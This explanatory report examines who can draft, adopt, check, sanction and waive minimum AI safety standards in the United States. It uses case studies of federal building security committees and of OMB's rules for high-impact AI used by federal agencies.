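# Who can set and enforce minimum AI safety standards when authority is divided

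## What it takes to make a minimum standard binding

A minimum safety standard, or baseline, is the lowest level of safety that everyone it covers must meet, though they may exceed it. Governments have long set baselines for buildings, medicines and electricity grids. In the past few years, officials and legislators in the United States and Europe have tried to set them for artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Usually one body writes the standard, another makes it binding, and a third enforces it, although sometimes no body does.

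As of November 2026, no US federal office has a general power to make a developer fix a model, even if a government test before release finds that the model will walk an amateur through an attack on a water utility. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, works by agreement with their developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. CAISI can tell a developer what it found, but the developer decides what to do. A bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would change this by generally requiring developers to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before deployment, MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. California's officials also cannot currently order an emergency halt, according to UA.News in *California proposes emergency shutdowns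 of dangerous AI models*.

### Five powers

Getting from the finding to the repair takes five kinds of authority, and no single body need hold them all.

Drafting power is the authority to write the content of a standard. Without it, developers have nothing definite to comply with. A developer and an inspector who both believe in "reasonable safety" can disagree in good faith about whether the water-utility model is reasonably safe. Adoption power is the authority to make a drafted standard mandatory. If nobody has it, a developer can ignore even an excellent, widely read standard.

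Checking power is the authority to inspect, test, audit or demand information to see whether someone meets the standard. Without it, enforcers have to wait for an accident or a whistleblower. American law treats it as a separate power. Under section 555 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the basic statute on how federal agencies act, an agency may not demand a report or an inspection unless the law authorises it. A U.S. Department of Justice report on administrative subpoenas likewise counted only powers that Congress had granted to agencies. An office that tests models by consent therefore lacks checking power in the strict sense, even if it has the skill to check, because the developer can stop sending models.

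Sanctioning power is the authority to impose a consequence. The U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act* defines "sanction" broadly to include fines, seizure of property, suspension of a licence and any "other compulsory or restrictive action". Without this power, a bad test result only provides information. That can be valuable, because an embarrassed developer may well fix the model, but a minimum standard must also bind developers who are not embarrassed.

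The last power is waiver, a recorded decision that a covered body need not meet a requirement. (The Act classes it as a form of "relief", which includes exemptions and exceptions.) Some waivers weaken the standard. But sooner or later any rule will fail to fit some case, and if there is no lawful way to be excused from it, people will break it quietly, with no record of who is running which risk. Waivers can also be granted too easily, as when the official who would have to pay for compliance also signs the waivers and nobody else reads them.

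### What happens to someone who ignores the text

The binding force of an instruction such as "Before release, test every model for its ability to attack computer networks, and fix what the tests find" depends on the kind of document it appears in.

Coglianese's *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* (2022) defines voluntary codes and standards as those developed by nongovernmental organisations rather than government agencies. Ignoring one carries no legal penalty, but a developer that does so may lose customers or find insurance harder to get.

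Guidance is an agency's published advice on good practice or on how it interprets the law. An agency cannot punish a firm merely for departing from guidance. It can punish the firm for breaking the law behind the guidance, and the firm will know in advance how the agency plans to argue its case. Where no such law exists, the agency cannot enforce the guidance against firms. Within government, by contrast, an agency that ignores instructions from above must answer to its superior.

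A contract term binds only those who sign the contract. If a federal purchase agreement requires tests and the developer skips them, the government can refuse to pay, end the contract or sue, depending on what the parties agreed. A developer that doesn't want to sell to the government can avoid the term. Contracts are faster to put in place than regulations because Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (as reproduced by Justia) requires public notice of proposed regulations but exempts matters of agency management and contracts.

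A regulation binds every firm within its scope, whether or not the firm agreed to it. The agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments first, and it must stay within the statute that empowers it. A firm that ignores the regulation faces whatever sanctions that statute provides. Congress can also write the standard directly into a statute, and then no agency can repeal it. But even a statute can be weak if Congress creates a duty without a penalty or names no one to enforce it.

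### Where American authority comes from

An executive order is the obvious instrument when a new model alarms the White House, because a president can issue one within days. But an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. Quoting a 1957 House committee report, the Service adds that such orders generally govern officials and agencies and "usually affect private individuals only indirectly".

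Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs federal officials but only invites AI developers to cooperate. The Secretary of Homeland Security "shall release" Binding Operational Directives, among other guidance, to speed up the cyber defence of civilian agencies. The Attorney General "shall prioritize" the enforcement of existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers. Officials who disregard these instructions must answer to the president. Developers "would be able to" give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, but they break no rule if they decline. Outsiders cannot use the order to compel the government to act, because its closing provisions create no right that anyone could enforce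 in court against the United States.

Under another clause of the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Congress remains free to authorise them, so the clause is narrower than Tech Policy Press suggested in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, which read it as forbidding the "FDA for AI" that some officials had earlier discussed. The clause probably changed little, since a general licensing scheme for private developers would have needed a statute anyway. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a new drug off the market because Congress made the agency's approval a condition of sale, and an FDA for AI would need a similar law to make its decisions binding.

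Agencies work under the same limit. Section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act bars them from imposing a sanction or issuing a substantive rule "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". A president cannot easily get around this by changing the rules himself, because agencies ordinarily amend regulations through public notice and comment, as FAS notes in *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?*. But he can tell agencies to use the powers they already have.

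Those powers sometimes reach further than expected. On 12 June 2026, CSIS reports, the federal government used an export control directive to block non-U.S. citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. The Commerce Department later rescinded the order, according to UA.News in *Anthropic proposes court blocks for risky AI models*. The order was binding on a private AI company and did not rely on a new AI statute. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to the water-utility problem, where the government wants the developer to repair the model before anyone, including Americans, uses it.

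Putting agencies on a committee does not solve the problem either. An interagency body, such as the Interagency Security Committee that writes security standards for federal buildings, normally has no budget or legal powers beyond those of its members. Order 14409 gives the design of its voluntary framework to the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security together. If none of the three can compel a developer to submit a model, they cannot do so jointly. A committee can still be useful because it can coordinate powers and resources that its members hold separately, such as one agency's laboratory and another's purchasing budget. Congress can also create a joint body by statute and give it powers of its own.

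### Why governments let others write the text

Officials who have all the legal authority they need still often leave the drafting of standards to outsiders. This has been the general rule in the United States for thirty years. In the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, Congress told federal agencies that they "shall use" technical standards from voluntary consensus standards bodies, the private associations in which engineers, companies and other interested parties agree on specifications. The Department of Energy's page on the act describes the wider policy as turning the government from a developer of internal standards into a customer of external ones. In the *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*, Congress found that private consensus standards had replaced thousands of the government's own.

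The 1995 Act contains a good model of a waiver because the exception is fairly easy to obtain but hard to hide. An agency may use another standard if a consensus standard would be unlawful or impractical, but the agency's head must send the reasons to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. OMB reports all these explanations to Congress every year.

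OMB's Circular A-119 explains how to carry out this policy. The main reasons given in the current version (OMB, 2016) are that the private sector has the specialists and that the government saves the expense of writing its own standards. Consent also matters, because companies that helped write a standard have less reason to call it unworkable later.

Speed is a weaker argument for adopting consensus standards than people often assume. An agency that adopts a finished text saves drafting time, but finishing the text is slow. To count as a consensus body under the Circular, an association must be open to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, give people time to review drafts and object, and hear appeals. It must also reach general agreement, though not unanimity. Few consensus committees could have matched the pace of the White House after Anthropic's restricted release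 of Mythos in April 2026, when, according to CSIS, it went from studying a review process to issuing an order within about two months.

Another objection is that the companies a standard will constrain are the ones writing it. OMB's main answer is the requirement of balance, and OMB also tells agencies to consider whether fees and other barriers exclude small firms and public interest groups. The stronger protection is that agencies hand over only the drafting, since the Circular leaves them the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable and what level of protection the public should have.

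For the water-utility model, a standards body might settle how to measure the help that a model gives an attacker, including which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow, and what tools the model may use. The agency would still decide how much help is too much. OMB makes a similar distinction when it advises agencies that methods of measurement and testing usually need less scrutiny than standards based on less objective factors. With AI, the two decisions are hard to separate, because a committee that picks easy tasks or allows only one attempt partly decides which models pass.

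In the Circular, OMB also favours performance standards, which state the required result and leave the method open, over prescriptive ones, which fix the design or the procedure. This second preference is harder to follow for AI because a performance standard needs a trustworthy test of the result. The measures CSIS found repeatedly in American state bills and international frameworks are mostly procedural duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks, and take steps to reduce them. A developer could do all four and still release a model that fails the water-utility test, unless someone also sets the level of danger at which release must wait.

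None of this gives an agency new power over private firms, so an agency that has no power to regulate frontier models still has none after finding a good standard for them. The 1995 Act tells agencies which standards to prefer when they are already regulating or buying something. The Circular has less legal force than the Act, since OMB based an earlier version on its authority over the management of the executive branch.

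### How a voluntary text becomes binding

A voluntary standard can become compulsory without any change to its wording. World Trade Organization rules, which OMB summarises in the Circular, define a "technical regulation" as a document on product characteristics "with which compliance is mandatory", so the specifications in a voluntary standard can later become part of a technical regulation.

An agency usually makes a standard binding through incorporation by reference, which means naming the standard in a regulation instead of copying it out. The standard then has the force of the regulation. Private bodies often hold the copyright and charge for copies, so people may have to pay to read a rule they must obey. Federal law requires the text to be "reasonably available" to those affected. The agency must summarise it when making the rule and explain where to find it, and OMB encourages standards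 bodies to offer free read-only access during the comment period.

Incorporation also ties the regulation to a particular edition of the standard, so a later revision by the standards body binds nobody until the agency updates the reference. OMB asks agencies to review each incorporated standard every three to five years, or sooner for urgent health and safety matters or to keep up with technology. It suggests a shorter rulemaking procedure for uncontroversial updates. For frontier models, agencies would probably have to use early reviews and the shorter procedure routinely.

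A contract can make a standard binding on the parties who sign it by referring to it. A court can also give a standard force after harm has occurred. If someone harmed by a model sues its developer for negligence, the judge or jury may consider the industry's published standard when deciding what reasonable care required. Ignoring the standard does not automatically prove negligence, and following it is not always a complete defence, but a standard with no penalty of its own can still contribute to a developer having to pay damages. In each case the sanction comes from the document or judgment that refers to the standard, so a reference in a purchase agreement provides only contract remedies.

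Each of the eight arrangements below, from federal building security to the bills now before Congress, divides the five powers differently.

| Arrangement | Who drafts? | Who adopts? | Who checks? | Who can sanction? | Who can waive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal building security | | | | | |
| AI used by US agencies | | | | | |
| Federal testing of frontier models | | | | | |
| White House Accord | | | | | |
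| State laws | | | | | |
| EU AI Act | | | | | |
| Electricity reliability | | | | | |
| Bills before Congress | | | | | |

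## Security standards for federal buildings

The Interagency Security Committee (ISC) writes the security standards for civilian federal buildings in the United States. For 28 years, a presidential order also directed it to oversee the security measures themselves. Even so, agencies carried out fewer than 1,800 of the more than 32,000 measures, such as cameras, fences and better lighting, that inspectors applying the committee's standards recommended between fiscal years 2017 and 2023. David Marroni gave the Senate these figures in *Federal Facilities* (2023) on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

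### Two executive orders

On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City, which housed 14 federal agencies and a daycare centre. Six months later, *Executive Order 12977* (Clinton, 1995) set up the Interagency Security Committee (ISC) as a permanent committee of agency representatives. The head of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's landlord, chaired it.

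Clinton directed the committee to write policies and standards for buildings that federal employees occupy for nonmilitary purposes, develop a strategy for ensuring compliance, and "oversee the implementation of appropriate security measures". Agencies had to "cooperate and comply", unless the Director of Central Intelligence found that doing so would endanger intelligence sources and methods. But Clinton set no penalty for agencies that failed to comply and gave the committee no say over its members' security budgets. The committee also depended on GSA for its own staff and funds.

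The committee made more progress writing standards than overseeing compliance with them. When GAO reviewed its work in 2002, it found that the committee had published some criteria but made little progress on compliance. GAO blamed weak leadership from GSA, limited staff and funding, and members' difficulty in reaching decisions. The Secretary of Homeland Security took over as chair in 2003, and a second review in 2004 found better coordination but limited action on compliance. In 2014, GAO compared the risk-assessment methods of 9 of the 53 member agencies with the committee's requirements and found that only three fully met them. GAO selected the nine, so the result can't safely be generalized to the other 44. The committee had no better figures because it did not require agencies to report on their compliance until 2019.

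In November 2023 President Biden revoked Clinton's order and replaced it with *Executive Order 14111* (2023). Clinton's order had made the committee responsible for overseeing the implementation of security measures. Under the new order, the committee develops a strategy for monitoring whether agencies implement its standards. The Secretary of Homeland Security does the monitoring, which must include benchmarks, regular reports from agencies and "risk-based compliance verification". Monitoring compliance with standards is narrower in one respect than overseeing security measures, because an agency can fully comply with the committee's standard and still decide not to install a recommended camera.

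In other respects the new order is stronger. Each agency must name a senior official responsible for compliance. Every two years the committee must send a summary of the results to the president's national security adviser and the director of OMB. OMB helps prepare the president's budget, so bad results now reach an office with influence over agencies' money, although the order does not require OMB to act on them. Biden added no penalty, and agencies' duty to support the committee's work still depends on available appropriations. Two days after he signed the order, officials responsible for building security told senators that it clarified their mission but that further steps could help get recommendations implemented, Government Executive (2023) reported.

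The standards also have some support in regulation. *The Risk Management Process* (2024), the committee's own document, says that GSA amended its rules in 2022 to clarify that agencies are responsible for meeting physical security standards in line with the ISC's. That rule covers only buildings under GSA's control.

### How inspectors arrive at a recommendation

*The Risk Management Process* is the committee's main standard, which it first issued in 2013 to combine several earlier standards. The process has five steps: set the building's security level, assess the risks, choose a strategy, carry it out, and measure how well it works. A hypothetical office building of 50,000 square feet, with 300 workers and three tenant agencies, illustrates the process.

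The building first gets between 1 and 4 points on each of five factors: the importance of the work inside, the building's value as a symbol, the number of people, the floor space, and the threat to the tenant agencies. It gets 3 points for having 300 people and 2 for its 50,000 square feet. Suppose it also gets 3 for its mission, 2 for symbolism and 3 for threat. The total is 13, the minimum for Level III. With 250 people, the total would have been 12, putting the building at Level II, where inspectors come every five years instead of every three. The tenants and inspectors can also move the level up or down by one for factors the points don't cover. The points can place a building no higher than Level IV, and agencies themselves decide which exceptional buildings belong at Level V.

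The tenants make the final decision on the building's security level after consulting the inspectors and the landlord. If they cannot agree, an ISC regional adviser may mediate, and after that the dispute goes to senior officials. The agencies that must pay for security therefore also help determine how much the building appears to need.

Level III comes with a "medium" baseline level of protection, whose measures the committee lists in a restricted appendix. This baseline is a starting package for planning a new building or lease. Once inspectors have assessed the actual risks, a new level of protection replaces it, which can be stricter or looser. If the inspectors find a very high risk of theft and a minimal risk of robbery, the building needs more than the medium package against theft and less against robbery.

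The committee does set one true minimum: protection may never fall below the Level I measures, whatever the conditions at the site. Those measures are in the same restricted appendix, which makes sense because they would help an attacker, but outsiders therefore cannot tell how demanding the minimum is.

The Federal Protective Service (FPS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, does the assessment for the imaginary building. FPS protects about 9,000 of the more than 100,000 civilian buildings in the executive branch, and GSA controls most of those 9,000. Most agencies protect their own buildings. For each possible attack or crime on the committee's list, FPS inspectors consider how likely someone is to attempt it, how exposed the building is and how much harm it would cause. They then work out the protection each risk requires, compare it with what the building has, and recommend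 measures to close the gap.

Within 45 days of their initial report, the inspectors must give the tenants a final version with a scope of work, a cost estimate and an explanation of how each measure would reduce the risk. The tenants then decide whether to adopt the measures. FPS can explain, advise and help to plan, but it cannot order anyone to install anything.

### Three tenants vote on new windows

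A building with two or more federal tenants must have a facility security committee, on which each rent-paying tenant has one representative. The Interagency Security Committee's *How to Conduct a Facility Security Committee* (2025), an appendix to the standard, sets the voting rules. Each tenant's vote and share of the cost are proportional to its floor space. The landlord and the inspectors also belong to the committee, but they can vote only if they occupy space and pay rent on it.

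Suppose FPS recommends stronger windows to protect the imaginary building against a bomb. They would cost $1.8 million, the estimate GAO's *Federal Facilities* (2023) gives for such work at one real building.

| Tenant | Floor space (sq ft) | Share of votes and cost | Share of the $1.8 million | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 24,000 | 48% | $864,000 | Yes |
| Agency B | 16,000 | 32% | $576,000 | Abstains |
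| Agency C | 10,000 | 20% | $360,000 | No |

Agency A is the largest tenant, so its representative chairs the meeting. Agency B's representative has no authority to commit money and has asked headquarters what to do, but has received no reply. Agency C expects to move out in two years and does not want to pay for windows it will use only briefly.

A valid vote needs at least half of the tenant organisations, and they must represent at least 51 per cent of the floor space. A and C meet both conditions without B, since they are two of the three tenants and occupy 68 per cent of the building. The proposal then needs more than 50 per cent of the weighted votes. The ISC tells committees to count an abstention as a "no", so the proposal fails with 48 per cent and the old windows stay. The chair records in the minutes the reasons for the abstention and the "no" vote, and the basis for accepting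 the risk.

Everyone has followed the rules. FPS assessed the building and made its recommendation, and the tenants voted in time and recorded their reasons in the minutes. In terms of the five powers, the tenants have granted themselves a waiver. An agency complies with the ISC's standard by making and recording this decision, even if it decides to do nothing.

Agency A could have pressed harder. When a committee cannot agree within its 90 days, the chair may refer the question to the security offices at each agency's headquarters, which have 30 days to find a plan that everyone accepts. If they fail, senior officials from the agencies have another 30 days to decide for the building. They can ask an ISC subcommittee for help, but no outsider casts a deciding vote, and if they still cannot agree, they may accept the risk. The tenants are also accepting the risk while the discussions continue,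 since the windows would be unchanged if a bomb threat came in the fifth month.

Now suppose that Agency B votes "yes" and the proposal passes with 80 per cent. Approval commits every tenant to paying its share, however its representative voted, so C owes $360,000. But C's headquarters may still refuse to release the money. The standard treats a refusal as another acceptance of risk, and C's security office must record the reason in the agency's risk register. It is debatable whether C has then broken a rule, because one provision makes it responsible for its share and another sets out the paperwork for not paying. Either way, A and B have $1.44 million for a $1.8 million project, and neither FPS nor the ISC can take the rest from C's budget.

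A large tenant can block a measure alone. In the ISC's sample table, which rounds the shares, the federal courts hold 50 per cent of the votes in a building with six tenants. If the courts vote "no", the other five tenants cannot pass the measure even if they all agree. The president cannot order the courts to change their vote, because the executive order binds only executive agencies.

### What happened to the recommendations

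For its 2023 report, GAO studied FPS's guidance and the database where inspectors record each recommendation, the tenants' decision and what happened afterward. The report repeated counts that GAO had published in September 2022, covering fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Marroni's testimony extended the counts to 2023.

| | Fiscal years 2017–2021 | Fiscal years 2017–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | More than 25,000 | More than 32,000 |
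| Buildings | Nearly 5,000 | More than 5,000 |
| No decision reported to FPS | 57% | More than half |
| Approved | 27% | 29% |
| Carried out | About 1,500 | Fewer than 1,800 |

In the first period, tenant agencies carried out about 6 per cent of the measures FPS recommended. Most of the rest went unanswered or were approved but not carried out. Tenants reported a decision on 43 per cent of the recommendations and approved 27 per cent, so they rejected at most about 16 per cent. FPS closed 70 per cent of the approved recommendations as not implemented, even though an approval is supposed to commit every tenant to pay.

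These counts do not show how unsafe the buildings are. "No response" means only that FPS did not receive a decision in time, and some tenants may have acted without telling the inspectors. Trimming a tree also counts the same as installing $1.8 million windows. Because FPS compares each building with the standard, it can recommend a measure that the building has no room for. Even sensible tenants would therefore fall short of 100 per cent, but that hardly explains why tenants approved thousands of measures and then dropped them.

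To learn why tenants do not act, GAO held six discussion groups with 27 representatives from 14 agencies, each representing a different building. It chose buildings with different numbers of tenants, recommendations and decisions. It left out buildings at the highest security level, where FPS had made few recommendations. GAO cautions that the answers do not represent all buildings, so they are better evidence of how decisions go wrong than of how often each problem occurs.

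Participants in all six groups discussed money. In two groups, they said that committees often approved cheap work, such as better lighting at an entrance or trimming trees that block a camera, while expensive measures often failed. In four groups, they said that some tenants could not get funds and that a measure went ahead only if every tenant paid its share, which is the problem that stopped the windows in the second version of the example.

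Participants in five groups said that committees also considered whether a measure was feasible and useful in their building. Some buildings were too old or cramped for some measures. Knowledge of the standards also mattered. In five groups, at least one participant had received no training on how to chair a facility security committee, although the ISC requires training for members.

Tenants failed to respond partly because they had little time. The rules then gave them 45 days, which participants in four groups called unreasonable. One said it took longer than that to arrange a meeting, collect estimates and discuss them. The 2024 edition of the standard allows 90 days, with no extension. The maximum is still 90 days, because a chair could grant a second 45-day period under the old rules.

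FPS inspectors told GAO that members of these committees do the work on top of their main jobs and may put it last. They also thought some members avoided responding to recommendations because they did not want their names on a rejection. The inspectors considered this a misunderstanding, since the agency accepts the risk and the member only represents the agency. The members' reluctance is understandable, though, because a member who doesn't respond leaves no signed decision for anyone to find after an attack.

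### From questionnaires to inspections

For years the ISC had little information about whether agencies complied with its standards. From 2019 it required them to fill in an annual questionnaire about their compliance. In 2021 all but one department or agency reported on its policies, and together they reported on about 11,000 buildings, or 70 per cent of the total. The answers suggested that headquarters generally had the right policies but that buildings met the standards less often. Agencies' average scores for policies had risen since 2019, while scores for buildings had not, perhaps because more buildings were reporting.

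In its questionnaire, the Interagency Security Committee (ISC) asked agencies how often they documented decisions to leave a risk in place, with answers from "never" to "always", but not how many recommended measures they had carried out or turned down. An agency could therefore report that it "usually" documented its decisions without the ISC learning whether it had installed recommended measures such as cameras. ISC officials told the Government Accountability Office that they had no plans to verify whether measures were in place, because agencies are responsible for tracking their own buildings and the committee's staff was too small to check every building's answers.

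In May 2023, GAO recommended that the ISC assess whether agencies carried out FPS's recommendations and identify cases where they had neither done so nor documented their acceptance of the risk. Marroni told the Senate that by October the ISC was finishing its checks of answers from 10 departments and agencies and had begun a pilot at 10 buildings.

According to follow-up notes on GAO's web page for the report, the ISC adopted a new procedure in November 2023. Its reviewers use FPS data or the agency's own records to find security measures missing from a building, then check whether acceptance of each risk was documented. The committee completed the pilot in May 2024 and found that accepted risks were largely undocumented. It planned to review more than 100 buildings that year. In January 2025 it showed GAO the questions about implementation it had added to the questionnaire.

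GAO has marked both recommendations as implemented. The ISC now asks better questions and checks some of the answers, but that does not show that tenants have installed more of the missing measures. The pilot result reflects especially poorly on the waiver system. Writing down the reason for a decision costs almost nothing and does not depend on another tenant's budget, so if agencies fail to do even that, lack of money cannot be the whole explanation.

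Later findings are similar. Government Executive (2026) reported in May that GAO had criticised the Department of Veterans Affairs, an ISC member since 1995, because officials there did not consistently document why they made certain security decisions with the resources they had, or consistently measure how well their protective measures worked. GAO recommended that the department fully implement the committee's standard.

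The fifth step of the process calls for testing because measures that are in place can still fail. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) describes tests in which investigators tried to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife past contract guards at selected federal buildings. The guards detected the prohibited items in 14 of 27 attempts. These tests concern FPS's supervision of its guards rather than the tenants' compliance with the ISC's standards, but a count of completed measures would have included all of those guard posts, even where the guards missed the items.

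### Oversight without money or penalties

The Interagency Security Committee (ISC) drafts the standards, and executive orders from two presidents made them binding on executive agencies. The Department of Homeland Security can check compliance and has recently begun to do so at individual buildings. The tenant agencies can waive the standards, and they are also the ones who would have to pay to meet them. No one has a power to impose sanctions that was designed for enforcing the standards. The ISC can recommend improvements and report poor results to the White House, but it cannot fine an agency, close a building, or make the improvements itself and bill the agency. The president could discipline an agency's leaders and Congress could attach conditions to its funds, but neither executive order makes these consequences routine.

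From 1995 to 2023, a single committee was formally responsible for both writing and enforcing security standards for federal buildings, yet recommended measures still stalled. Combining the jobs did not help much, because the committee's oversight amounted to asking questions. It could not fund agencies that lacked the money for the measures or penalize agencies that refused to pay for them. This poses a problem for the view that standards stall because one body writes them and another enforces them.

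There is still a good case for leaving these decisions to tenants. The ISC argues that the members of a facility security committee "have the best perspective" on how much security their building needs. Agency C's reluctance to buy windows for a building it will soon leave is reasonable, and the standard itself lists a lease close to its end as an example of when an investment may not be worthwhile. Local knowledge can also improve a recommendation. One of GAO's participants described a committee that could not afford all the cameras FPS wanted, so it bought several to cover the entrances, where it thought the risk was highest. The committee might have bought no cameras if it had been required to buy all or none.

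Security can also disrupt an agency's work. Thorough visitor screening may suit a law enforcement agency but cause long queues at a benefits office on the floor below. Someone has to weigh security against this disruption, and a national committee would struggle to do that for thousands of buildings.

The argument is weaker where the people who decide are not the people at risk. An agency's votes depend on its floor space, so one with a large archive and few staff can outvote a crowded office. Visitors have no vote. A childcare centre automatically gives a building the highest score for population, but its director sits on the committee without a vote. This is strange, because the system began after an attack on a building with a daycare centre in it. The decision is also often less local than it seems, because many representatives have to ask headquarters for money, where their request competes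 with others from people who may never have visited the building.

These problems could be solved without the ISC taking over every decision about cameras and windows. Tenants could keep their discretion if someone outside the building reviewed their reasons for refusing a measure and could reject inadequate reasons. A central fund could advance Agency C's $360,000 and cover other measures that tenants approve but cannot pay for. The first change would require an institution with the authority to overrule a tenant, and the second would require one with its own budget, but the ISC currently has neither.

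## Rules for AI used by federal agencies

White House officials wrote the rules for AI used by civilian federal agencies as memoranda. These rules are newer than the statutes Congress passed on federal information security, and they leave more decisions to the agencies. The statutes let the Department of Homeland Security make an agency disconnect a vulnerable computer, although the department cannot make an agency install a security camera. They also let the White House put pressure on an agency's technology budget.

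### How Congress divided information security

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, drafts the security standards. By law, it sends each one to the Commerce Secretary with advice on how much of it to make compulsory. Section 11331 of Title 40 of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary six months to decide. The Secretary has discretion over many standards but not over the minimum security requirements, which "shall be compulsory and binding". An agency may adopt stricter rules if they include every compulsory provision. The president may change or reject a standard but cannot delegate that decision.

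Until 2002, the Secretary could also waive a compulsory standard if it would harm an agency's mission or cost too much, and could delegate this power to agency heads. The current section has no such clause, so an agency cannot use it to request a waiver when a compulsory standard is too expensive.

Sections 3551 to 3558 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code assign the remaining duties. Section 3553, *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, requires the director of OMB to ensure that agencies adopt the standards on time and comply with them. Section 11303 of Title 40 lets the director enforce this by recommending a smaller technology budget for an agency or restricting technology money that Congress has already provided.

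The Secretary of Homeland Security handles daily operations, mostly through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which issues binding operational directives to civilian agencies. In Directive 22-01 of November 2021, CISA began a list of software flaws that attackers were already exploiting. By default, agencies had two weeks to fix newer flaws and six months to fix those catalogued before 2021. When a serious threat appears, the Secretary can order an agency to take any lawful action needed to protect a system. The Secretary may also search agencies' systems for intruders and weaknesses "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies".

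Agency heads must comply. Each year, an agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog) or an outside auditor evaluates the agency's security. OMB summarises the results for Congress and must also report any use of its budget powers.

These powers are strong but narrow. They mostly do not cover military, intelligence and other national security systems, and they concern only information security. CISA could tell an agency to disconnect an AI system that leaks taxpayers' records, but it probably could not stop the agency from using a secure system that picks the wrong taxpayers to audit.

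### OMB's minimum practices for AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI through memoranda. The first, M-24-10 of March 2024, set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems. On 3 April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which keeps many of the practices but applies them to a single category, "high-impact AI".

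AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to jobs or government services, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. A system can qualify even if a human makes the final decision. The old test was broader. It covered systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

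OMB lists 15 kinds of AI use, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who gets benefits and screening job applicants, and presumes they are high-impact when the AI serves as a principal basis for the decision. An agency can conclude that a particular system used for one of these purposes does not meet the definition of high-impact, but an official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The officer must give OMB the explanation if it asks, and the agency must publish a summary.

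For each high-impact use, the agency must:

1. test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
2. write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and rights, with comments from a reviewer who did not help develop it and the signature of the official accepting the risk;
3. monitor the system for poor performance and harm;
4. train the people who operate it;
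5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal;
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

OMB does not say how accurate a system must be. An agency that uses facial recognition to identify suspects, for example, must test the software but decides for itself how many false matches are too many. The reviewer works for the agency, and OMB encourages agencies to let the official responsible for the system's results accept the risk.

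Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver, and only for a specific system. The officer must find in writing that a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The waiver does not need OMB's approval. Small, short pilots are exempt from the practices if the chief AI officer certifies them.

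Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put the practices in place. If a high-impact use still did not comply and had no waiver, the agency had to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This is stricter than the standard for federal buildings, under which tenants can keep old windows if they record that they accept the risk. But each agency judges its own compliance and is responsible for turning off its own systems.

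### What agencies had done by the deadline

The government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 are high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of these. The inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes answers and inventories that vary widely.

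| Agency | Position around the April 2026 deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed its monitoring as unfinished and its independent review as incomplete |
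| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about an appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Did not answer FedScoop and had not posted updated inventories |

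The last row includes the Department of Commerce, which contains NIST, and the Department of Homeland Security, which issues binding security directives to other agencies. Homeland Security had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. It also had some of the most sensitive systems, including Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and identify them by searching a database.

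OMB does not appear to have published how many systems met the deadline, received waivers or were shut down. The nearest figure comes from Brookings, which found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about managing risks. Agencies began publishing those inventories in January, so some may have filled the gaps by April. A blank field also doesn't prove that nobody tested the system, though an agency that had done the work could easily have filled it in.

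Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop describes only one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department's chief AI officer waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had already classified the tool as not high-impact, so it may not have needed a waiver.

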